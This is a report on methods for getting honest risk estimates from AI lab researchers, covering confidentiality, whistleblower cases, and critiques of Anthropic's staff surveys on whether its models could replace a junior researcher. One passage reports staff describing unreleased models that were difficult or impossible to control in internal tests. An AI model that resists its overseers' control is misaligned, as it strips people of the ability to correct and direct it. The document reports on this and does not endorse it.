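# Eliciting candid risk judgments from AI researchers under confidentiality

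## What lab researchers are asked, what they fear, and what confidentiality means

AI companies, the outside evaluators who test their models, and governments rely on the people who build those models to say how capable and dangerous the models are. Formal tests answer part of that question, but researchers still have to judge whether a test missed something, whether a safeguard will hold, and whether the next training run is a good idea. Eliciting candid risk judgments means collecting those opinions in a way that lets researchers say what they believe without suffering for it. Most of the methods come from survey research, statistics, forecasting and accident reporting, because hardly anyone has tested them on AI researchers.

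A lab might want to know how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can answer that question without a definition of catastrophe, a date, and some rule about what counts as causing one.

In a survey, everyone gets the same wording, perhaps "How likely is it that this model will contribute, within two years of release, to an event that kills 1,000 people or more?", with boxes for under 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 20% and over 20%. The company learns how opinion divides among its staff, but it has to word the question carefully. The journalist Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humanity losing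 control of advanced AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so a consistent person could not give it the higher probability.

A forecaster gives a probability that someone can later check against events, such as the probability that, by 31 December 2028, an official inquiry will name this model as a cause of 1,000 or more deaths. The organiser can grade such forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Grading requires a record that links answers to a person, or at least a pseudonym, over many questions. Grading works badly for catastrophes because a single outcome hardly separates a forecaster who said 2% from one who said 8%. An organiser would do better to ask about nearer and more frequent events, such as whether testers will defeat a given safeguard within ninety days.

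A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has failed and writes down why. The instruction might be: "It is December 2028 and the model has caused a catastrophe. Describe what happened." Participants don't have to claim that they expect this, so an alarming answer feels less disloyal. The exercise produces descriptions of how failure could happen, but no probabilities. However, a paragraph on how a particular safeguard failed reveals much more about who wrote it than a multiple-choice answer does.

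### Anonymity, confidentiality, deniability

The terms used here are easily confused. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) cites a presidential commission that was already trying in 1971 to stop people from using "privacy" and "confidentiality" interchangeably. Three terms need fixed meanings below.

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including the people who run it, can link an answer to a person. In a confidential survey, someone can make that link but promises not to reveal it. A confidential survey is only as safe as its custodian, the person or body that holds the raw answers and any link to names. A survey offers deniability if chance may have produced a recorded answer, so the answer does not prove what the respondent thinks.

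A survey response can identify the person who gave it even without a name. Suppose Dana is the only member of a nine-person team who works on biological misuse. An outside body sends the team a paper form that has no space for a name but asks for the respondent's main subject. Dana ticks "biology" and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30%.

Dana's form is unsigned, but anyone who knows the team can tell it is hers. Survey researchers call this re-identification, which means working out who gave an answer after the names have been removed, and here it takes no skill. Removing the subject question helps only partly. If Dana explains her 30% by pointing to a result that only she has seen, the explanation identifies her. If she leaves the explanation out too, her number is mixed in with eight others from people who know less biology than she does, and the organiser loses the most valuable information.

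The organiser can honestly offer Dana confidentiality, meaning that a custodian outside her chain of management reads the form and releases only figures for the whole team. She then has to decide whether she trusts the custodian.

Dana could answer a tick-box question and keep deniability if chance partly determined her answer. Suppose the form asks whether she puts the risk above 10%, and she flips a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully; on tails she flips again and writes "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. She will then write "yes" three times in four if she does put the risk above 10%, and one time in four if she doesn't. A "yes" wouldn't prove her view to her manager, though a manager who began at even odds would move to 75%. With several hundred respondents, an analyst can correct for the coin flips and estimate the group's true rate. With only one specialist, there is no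 group rate to estimate, and the method hides Dana's view from the organiser as much as from her manager.

### What a researcher stands to lose

Equity is the best-documented loss. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who raise concerns, has gathered cases from public sources. According to its *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up*, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity, 85% of his family's net worth, when he left in 2024 and refused to sign away his right to criticise the company. The sums at stake may have grown since. Nolan reported that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

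Equity also creates a problem that no privacy method can solve. If people believe a researcher's alarming answer and her company shelves its next model, her shares could fall in value even if no one traces the answer to her.

Lost promotions and lost access to information are harder to document, since a manager can pass someone over or leave them out of a meeting without giving a reason. A researcher whom colleagues have shut out of a project would also have less information for judging its risks. The evidence on future employment consists of individual stories. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 and, by AIWI's account, still has no job. Of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection, three founded organisations and one still works for the company he raised concerns about. AIWI picked its cases from more than seventy, and several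 come from outside AI labs, so they show that these things happen but give little evidence of how often.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign extremely broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that the terms would have barred even criticism based on publicly known facts. Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote that the ban lasted for life and that former employees would breach the agreement just by acknowledging it existed, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

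Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Days later, Gizmodo reported on leaked papers that suggested otherwise, showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and that it was releasing most of them from the nondisparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

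If Altman's account of the clawbacks is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat. But someone who was aware of the clause in 2023 and deciding whether to speak could not have known whether the company would use it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to stop withholding vested benefits to punish criticism, to allow open criticism so long as it protects trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. "Verifiably" means that an employee could check for herself that nobody could link her to the concern, rather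 than having to trust a promise of confidentiality, as she would with a confidential hotline.

The signatures are a small piece of evidence. Six of the eight former employees gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did; the other four, all then at OpenAI, signed as "Anonymous". Presumably somebody checked that those four worked there, and if so, they were protected by confidentiality rather than anonymity.

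The affair later helped prompt bills to protect AI whistleblowers. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who was by then working at Anthropic, attached a declaration under his own name accusing Altman of lying to staff about what he knew of the company's practices and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI's promise did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold point out that other labs could still propose similar contracts, and that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the suit would fail.

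The risk of detection has gone up. AIWI lists sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists without giving their names. In an entry for February 2026, it describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had connected to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with company records to find out which employees had access to the leaked facts. AIWI relied on press reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them. The same comparison with company records would work on a free-text survey answer if management ever saw one.

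When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two people who still worked there publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". So at least some staff at one company can give a frightening estimate in public and keep their jobs. But both men lead safety teams at a company whose chief executive warns about the pace of development, and an engineer on a product team elsewhere may not feel so free.

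Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that staff found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees told her that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were and might put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

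Readers cannot tell how many of Mills's sources were employees, how many came from each company, or who declined to talk. Still, Hubinger and Marks spoke by name about the technology, the industry and the lack of a solution, while the unnamed sources spoke about particular unreleased models and their own executives. This is too few people to prove anything, but perhaps it is no longer dangerous for researchers to state the risk as a percentage, only to give the details that would make the percentage useful.

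### Four ways for the figure to go wrong

Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers believe that the risk from the next model exceeds 10%. An organiser who reports "40%" has measured opinion correctly.

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers privately believe a model's risk belongs in a survey's top box. Under-reporting means giving a milder answer than one believes because the true one could harm them. If everyone replies but half of the worried 40 tick a lower box, the organiser reports 20%. Nonresponse bias arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not. If all the replies are honest but only 20 of the worried 40 respond, compared with 50 of the other 60, the organiser reports 20 of 70, or 29%. Exaggeration means overstating the risk, as when ten people who privately put it at 5% tick the top box to delay the release, and the organiser reports 50%. People who want the launch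 to go ahead may likewise understate the risk to influence the decision rather than out of fear. With honest misjudgment, the organiser correctly reports that 40% are worried, but either the 40 or the 60 are wrong about the model.

Confidentiality mainly helps with under-reporting and nonresponse, because fear contributes to both. It doesn't correct misjudgment, and full anonymity may make misjudgment harder to correct, because nobody can follow up with an unknown respondent to ask what she saw. Confidentiality may well make exaggeration worse, since an unnamed researcher who puts the risk at 50% doesn't have to defend that number to colleagues who work on the same systems. Nobody seems to have measured how common such exaggeration is inside AI labs.

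Surveys of lab staff miss worried researchers who have already left, a problem ordinary surveys rarely face. A poll of Anthropic's staff the week after Coxon resigned would have missed him. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a survey also loses the most when senior staff don't respond. They have good reason not to, because they are few and easy to identify.

### Does protection change the answers?

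In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity. Presenting such behaviour as common rather than rare had no effect. In a class where 40% had cheated and nobody confessed falsely, those rates would give 10% in a confidential survey and about 30% in an anonymous one.

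In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) reported three studies with college students in which complete anonymity sometimes raised reports of undesirable attributes but consistently made reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that will do. Their explanation is that a student who is not accountable for an answer has less reason to take care over it. The work is valuable because it checked accuracy independently, whereas most researchers in this field assume that if anonymity produces more admissions, the answers are more truthful.

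The two findings can both be true. Admitting to cheating takes courage but almost no thought, while estimating the chance of a catastrophe takes a lot of both. An organiser who switches from confidentiality to anonymity may therefore get more candid but less careful estimates from the same people.

There is another reason to be wary of higher figures. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, wrote to 324 male veterans of the 1990–91 Gulf War era who had applied for disability benefits, and asked about sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health. They randomly assigned each man to one of three arrangements. In the first, the questionnaire carried an identifying code. In the second, only the return envelope did, and staff separated the two on arrival. In the third and most private, the man returned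 an unmarked questionnaire and, separately, a numbered postcard showing he had replied.

Response rates in the three groups were 56.0%, 63.3% and 62.3%, differences that chance could easily produce. Doubling the payment from $10 to $20 had a much larger effect, raising the response rate from 52.8% to 68.1%. Estimates of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% across the groups, and the highest came from the envelope group, which had the middle level of privacy. If privacy simply made men more honest, the highest estimate should have come from the postcard group, which had the most privacy. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the privacy arrangements attracted different kinds of men. Similarly, if a lab makes its survey anonymous and gets more alarming answers, staff might have become more candid, worried staff who used to stay away might have started responding, or worried staff might now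 be over-represented. The organiser cannot tell which without knowing something about those who did not reply.

Promising confidentiality can also make people less willing to take part. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, ran three experiments in Germany on surveys with harmless subjects. They approached 159 students in the canteen at Mannheim University about a study of student life and gave them no assurance, one sentence promising anonymity, or a detailed assurance with a data-protection leaflet. The stronger the assurance, the fewer agreed to take part. They found out why with a further 48 students. Those who got the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, and thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. The single sentence did not raise these concerns.

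For their remaining experiment, they wrote to 198 residents of the town of Viernheim. Of those they could reach, 41.9% agreed to take part when the letter didn't mention confidentiality, and 22.2% agreed when it came with the detailed assurance. The gap then narrowed, because 12 of the 14 people who agreed after receiving the assurance returned the questionnaire, compared with 16 of 26 in the other group. The final return rates were 25.8% without the assurance and 19.0% with it. The researchers call that difference marginally significant, but it amounts to four questionnaires, so it is weak evidence.

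Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experimental literature and found no general benefit from stronger assurances, but a small, statistically significant one when the questions were sensitive. An earlier experiment by Singer, summarised by Mayer, found that asking respondents to sign a consent form lowered the response rate. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, suggests why promises so often achieve little. Americans who resented the census objected to the government asking at all, which a guarantee against disclosure did not address. Such a guarantee likewise does not address the objection of a researcher who dislikes what her company will do with the aggregated answers.

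### How far students and the public can stand in for AI researchers

Nobody appears to have run any of these experiments on AI researchers, so their relevance here depends on how well the results generalize. The students in Ong and Weiss's study were confessing to something they had done, which the experimenters could check, whereas a risk estimate is an opinion about the future that often can't be checked yet. The stakes also differ. A person with $2 million at risk may respond more strongly to real protection than an undergraduate does, or may not trust any protection at all.

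Group size probably matters most. The 74% admission rate comes from students who could stay anonymous in a group of 155. Dana can be identified even if her form is unsigned, so she is in roughly the same position as the students who had only a promise, 25% of whom told the truth.

The German results on suspicion should apply less here. People asked about student life had no reason to feel nervous until they were given a leaflet, whereas a lab employee asked about catastrophe already knows the subject is delicate. The small benefit that Singer, Von Thurn and Miller found for sensitive questions is the better guide. But Mayer reports a survey, published by Singer in 1984, in which better-educated respondents were more likely to think both that a promise of confidentiality would make a difference and that nothing guaranteed it. Both may be true of AI researchers, who are highly educated, and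 some of them have a further reason for doubt because they build the kind of software that can match a paragraph to its author.

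## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model could replace a researcher

In February 2026, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic needed candid answers from its researchers. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worries that a model that can do AI research might speed up AI progress until nobody could assess the risks in time. It asked sixteen technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was at or near the threshold. Five gave answers that pointed to yes, but Anthropic then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model was at or near it.

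### Why the decision came down to a survey

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this threshold out, since a model that failed them could hardly do a researcher's job. The tests could no longer rule out much by the time of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety testing. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the usual scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, well above the pass mark of 4. It scored 0.612 on a second group of research tasks, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out.

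The model failed a few tests, including one that involved writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. But passing the others didn't show that it could do a junior researcher's job, because the tests were short, well-defined problems, while the job requires running a vague project for a week and guessing what the organisation would want. Anthropic therefore wrote that its determination rested "primarily on an internal survey" of staff who had used the model.

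If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must write a case explaining how it has contained the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. It had already promised to write one for Opus 4.6, whatever the survey found. But Anthropic then used the survey's sixteen answers in its February 2026 Risk Report as the main support for a much larger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

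### The five who heard back

Anthropic asked respondents whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance work, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate.

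Eleven people said the model was unlikely to replace a researcher. Three said it was likely to with the improvements, and two said it already could. The organisers then sent direct messages only to those five.

Their reason was that several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it had barely made them more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated it lower.

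That is believable, because respondents could easily misread how much scaffolding the question allows them to assume. In the same system card, Anthropic noted that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold if the scaffolding were powerful enough. Two people with the same opinion of the model could therefore answer differently, with one saying yes because they imagined three months of extraordinary engineering and the other saying no because they imagined routine tool-building.

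However, the eleven could have misread the question too. If a researcher thought the model had to match a senior colleague, they would have ticked "unlikely" and nobody would have followed up. Suppose that 20 of 100 staff believe a model meets the threshold, and that one person in ten ticks the wrong box after misreading the question. Eighteen of the 20 believers tick yes, and so do eight of the other 80, which makes the first count 26. If the organisers question only those 26, they correct the eight mistaken answers but miss the two believers who ticked no, so they report 18. They would get the true figure of 20 by questioning everybody.

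With these numbers, selective follow-up is more accurate than no follow-up, since 18 is closer to the truth than 26. When few people hold a view, most misreadings will make it seem more common than it is. But selective follow-up can only lower the count. If six of the 18 back down because a message from the organisers feels like a challenge, the company reports 12.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised the point in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reasoning that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR rated the problem as minor. Based on Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges, it saw no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone, but it did not see the messages themselves.

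"Minor" may be about right for judging Opus 4.6. But staff who know that only worrying answers bring a personal message have a small incentive to under-report their concerns in the next survey, however friendly the message was.

The messages also show that this survey was not anonymous, because writing to five people about their answers required knowing who gave them. It was confidential at best, and Anthropic's description of it included neither a promise to respondents nor a custodian for the raw answers.

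### The form itself

METR's more serious criticism concerns the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a researcher who gave the model a 45% chance of replacing a junior colleague in that time and one who gave it a 0.1% chance. If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same zero, even though 40% is not very low. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning that it casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the main conclusion. It suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances under 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

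The survey's wording also favoured one answer. The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being the stricter set of safeguards that a more dangerous model would need. It opened by describing staff's answers as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", which allowed for either outcome. But the crucial question was in a table headed as covering capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see which answer their employer expected. METR didn't object to telling people what a survey is for, and rated these issues as minor, but it thought the framing might nudge staff towards understating the model's capabilities.

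Stating the consequence could also have led researchers who wanted tighter safeguards to exaggerate, though with sixteen named respondents this seems less likely than quiet agreement.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five respondents, when contacted, didn't directly say that the model fell short of the threshold, but "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic still included that person when it wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR proposed saying instead that, after follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from an updated version only because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also expected Anthropic to restore the word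 "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements and the Risk Report had left out.

Some of METR's objections would apply even to a flawless survey. A model might do all the coding and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. This could dramatically speed up AI progress without fully replacing any researcher. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably correct but needed an argument to support it.

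METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the Risk Report to go on. METR's freedom to criticize was limited, since it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants to work without the veto in future.

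### How much sixteen answers can rule out

METR also listed the sample size as a minor issue. If Anthropic had drawn its sixteen people at random from a large technical staff, and a share *p* of that staff believed the model met the threshold, the chance that none of the sixteen held that view would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That chance is about 19% if *p* is 10%, and it falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 17%. A result of zero out of sixteen is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 17% of the staff believing the model met the threshold.

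Counting the person who never answered as a believer raises the figure to one in sixteen, and the same calculation then gives an upper limit of 26%. The first answers, five out of sixteen, give 31%, with a 95% range from 11% to 59%. A reader who saw only the headline would think that nobody at Anthropic thought a model could replace a researcher, but from the first answers alone might think that half the staff did.

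All of these figures look more precise than they are, because Anthropic chose its respondents for variety rather than at random. They also measure how many respondents hold an opinion, not how likely it is to be right. Those who thought the model could replace a researcher might be the only ones who had either given it a hard enough task or misunderstood the question.

### Mythos Preview, with no follow-up

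Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people two months later for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), one respondent thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had in February, but it did not hold one this time.

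| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Replacement already possible | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement possible within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 ("50% chance") |
| Both groups together, first answers | 31% | 28% |
| Whom the organisers questioned again | those five | nobody |
| Count after follow-up | 0, with one person not answering directly | none taken |

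Judging by respondents' first answers, concern hardly changed between the two surveys, and if anything it fell. The published figure rose from none of sixteen respondents to five of eighteen entirely because the procedure changed.

The first answers barely changed between the surveys, which is odd because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. About a quarter of staff may have misread the question each time, which would support Anthropic's explanation. People may also expect more of a junior researcher once they have a better model to compare one with. Or the surveys, with samples of sixteen and eighteen, could easily have been too small to detect a real change.

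Anthropic did not say whether the second survey was anonymous. The remark about a dialogue suggests that Anthropic knew whom it would have talked to, although it could also have written to all eighteen.

Anthropic no longer based its decision mainly on the survey, but on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. The officer had talked to employees and watched how their research was going. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for that judgment. Staff opinion still influenced the decision through those conversations, but a worried researcher's only protection in them is the officer's discretion.

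Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic reported that staff had made several claims in the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself. The company looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims had introduced some selection bias. The same caution about questioning only one side applies to the five messages in February.

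### Fourfold productivity

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI help. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very large answers, was about fourfold. In the February survey, the median reported gain was 100%, or a doubling, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The fourfold figure came from a larger survey of a different group, which METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll.

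Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It begins by noting that nobody outside the company knew what the question had been. "Four times as productive" could mean that, to do equally well without AI, the company would need its people to work four times as fast, or would need four times as many people. It could also mean only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

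Redwood Research calculated what would follow from the strong reading. It assumed that, with computing power held constant, progress in AI methods grows with the speed of researchers' work raised to the power 0.55. Staff working four times as fast would then speed up that research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so the total would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or around 1.75 times the normal pace. Anthropic's own threshold for alarm is twice the normal pace. By this calculation, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to reach it. Anthropic believed that the uplift its staff reported would have to be roughly ten times larger, or near fortyfold.

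So a fourfold gain could mean that the company is close to its alarm threshold or far from it, depending on what the respondents had in mind and which model of progress is right. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, and it believed that well-informed employees would give a number nearer 1.5 than 4. It wanted companies to publish the exact question and how long respondents had spent on it, but thought it would be even better for an outside body to run such surveys across several companies.

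In an early 2025 trial, METR measured how long developers took with and without AI, and found that on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR cited this work in its review of the Opus 4.6 survey as a reason to doubt that staff could judge what a model might do for them. But an error in that direction would mean that staff overrate models, which would be reassuring on the replacement question. METR was more concerned about asking people to estimate the upper limit of what a model could do with better tools when they had hardly used it. Errors in those estimates could go either way.

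The size of the early-2025 error may not carry over either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but newer ones seem to speed developers up considerably. METR can no longer measure this well with the same kind of trial because of nonresponse bias: some developers now decline to take part or keep some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its raw data suggest.

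Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because a researcher might, for example, spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week but is of little use. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the averages may not represent anyone else, but the same respondents reported both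 speed and value.

METR advises AI companies to put such questions to managers or to specialists in productivity. Redwood Research similarly cares more about the views of employees who have thought hard about the subject than about a representative sample. Choosing respondents in these ways would probably make the answers more accurate, but it also shrinks the group. A company may employ only a handful of people who meet Redwood Research's standard, and their colleagues could guess who they are.

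Anthropic surveyed 132 people for its 2025 study of how its engineers use Claude. It reached some through internal channels and approached others directly, so the organisers knew at least whom they had approached. When answers aren't confidential, the direction of the bias depends on the question. An employee who wants to please her employer will overstate the model's abilities in a productivity survey and understate them in a survey about a safety threshold. Companies therefore can't correct for loyalty by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

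### From opinions back to tests

By late summer Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root causes of problems that the company's researchers had solved in their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's next risk report in a post titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. By his account, Mythos Preview solved 54.8% of the problems, Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, and an unreleased model solved 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

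With a test of this kind, nobody has to put their name to an alarming answer. But somebody had to choose 85%, so fewer people were now judging the same question the sixteen had faced. Other parts of the report also relied on opinion. Mowshowitz writes that substantial numbers of engineers were now saying that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, though he gives no figures. Anthropic assessed AI's effect on robotics research by interviewing one person, who estimated a speed-up of 10%. The company concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident of this than before.

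Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is dated 1 September 2026 and follows the same pattern. The headings in its section on automated research cover the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, CoBench, other measures of acceleration, the trend in overall capability and outside testing, but none mentions a staff survey. Anthropic judged that the risk was low and that the model was well below its human researchers, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this.

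If Anthropic has dropped the survey, that is a pity. Tests eventually stop being informative, as the ones for Opus 4.6 did, and people who use an unreleased model every day notice things that no test measures.

### Asking everyone again

The organisers were right to want a second answer in February, and they could have got one without singling anyone out. The following design uses only ordinary survey practices, though nobody seems to have tried it on AI researchers.

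A custodian outside the company gives each invited researcher a random code, for example by having people draw sealed cards from a box, and keeps no record of who has which. Each person uses the code to fill in a form on the custodian's website, from a device that the company doesn't manage. The form has a neutral title, such as "Survey on Opus 4.6 and research work", and asks for a percentage instead of offering boxes to tick. It also asks roughly how many hours the person has spent with the model, in broad bands, but doesn't ask for their team.

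A week later all respondents return with their codes, including those who gave the most reassuring answers. Each sees their first answer beside a fuller definition of the threshold, with borderline cases. For example, a model counts if it needs three months of routine tool-building, but not if it needs a colleague to check its work every day. The website also flags contradictions, using the same rules for everyone. Someone who says the model can handle week-long projects alone but has a 2% chance of replacing a junior researcher gets the same polite query as someone who says it can't handle such projects but is likely to replace one. Respondents then keep or change their figure and tick a reason: they had read the threshold differently, they have changed their mind, or their answer stands.

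With those ticks, Anthropic could have reported how many of the five respondents had misread the question and how many had reconsidered their answer. It could also have learned whether any of the eleven had misread it in the other direction.

One drawback of this design is that a fixed set of borderline cases, unlike a direct message, can't uncover a misunderstanding that nobody foresaw. The custodian could partly make up for this by exchanging written messages with respondents through their codes, provided it chose the respondents at random and passed on only paraphrases, since free text can identify its author. People may also take less care when nobody can hold them to an answer, as the experiments with students suggest, although asking them to look at it a second time might help. Even with neutral wording, a second request may hint that the first answer was wrong, though everyone gets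 the same hint.

The company would publish only the totals for each set of answers, along with the number of people it invited and the number who replied. With a group as small as sixteen, the custodian might have to add random noise to the totals. Anyone who skipped the second round would stay in the first set of results and be recorded in the second as missing, not as a no.

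## Asking lab employees from outside: an anonymous survey and two open letters

An outside organisation that surveys lab employees anonymously has to verify that each respondent works at a lab without learning who they are. Without that check, anyone could pose as an employee. When Anthropic surveys its own staff, it already knows that they work there, but the employees have to trust the company with their answers.

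Impostors can change a survey's result a lot. Suppose 60 employees reply and 30 of them say they would be afraid to raise a concern. If 20 outsiders also reply and all say they would be afraid, the organiser reports 50 of 80, or about 63%, when the figure among employees is 50%.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

In 2026 AIWI launched a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. It covers whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from raising them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. It therefore measures the conditions that lead to under-reporting rather than how dangerous respondents think the models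 are.

Every survey question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI promises not to track network addresses or use cookies, and to store any contact details separately from the answers. It also tells people to use a personal device on a private network, and provides a code that someone at a work computer can scan with their own phone. Encryption hides what respondents type, but an employer that manages their laptop can still see that they visited the survey.

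Dana can check some of these protections herself, such as whose phone she is using, but not what AIWI does with network addresses. A website needs the address of each device that connects to it in order to send back the page, so AIWI can only promise not to keep the addresses. This part of the survey is therefore confidential rather than anonymous. Dana could avoid relying on that promise by connecting through Tor, which relays traffic through several computers so that the website receives only the address of the last one.

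AIWI also offers interviews and suggests booking them under an email alias. Its suggestions include adding "+survey" to a Gmail username, but this leaves the original username visible before the plus sign. AIWI also lists forwarding services that hide the username, such as Apple's Hide My Email.

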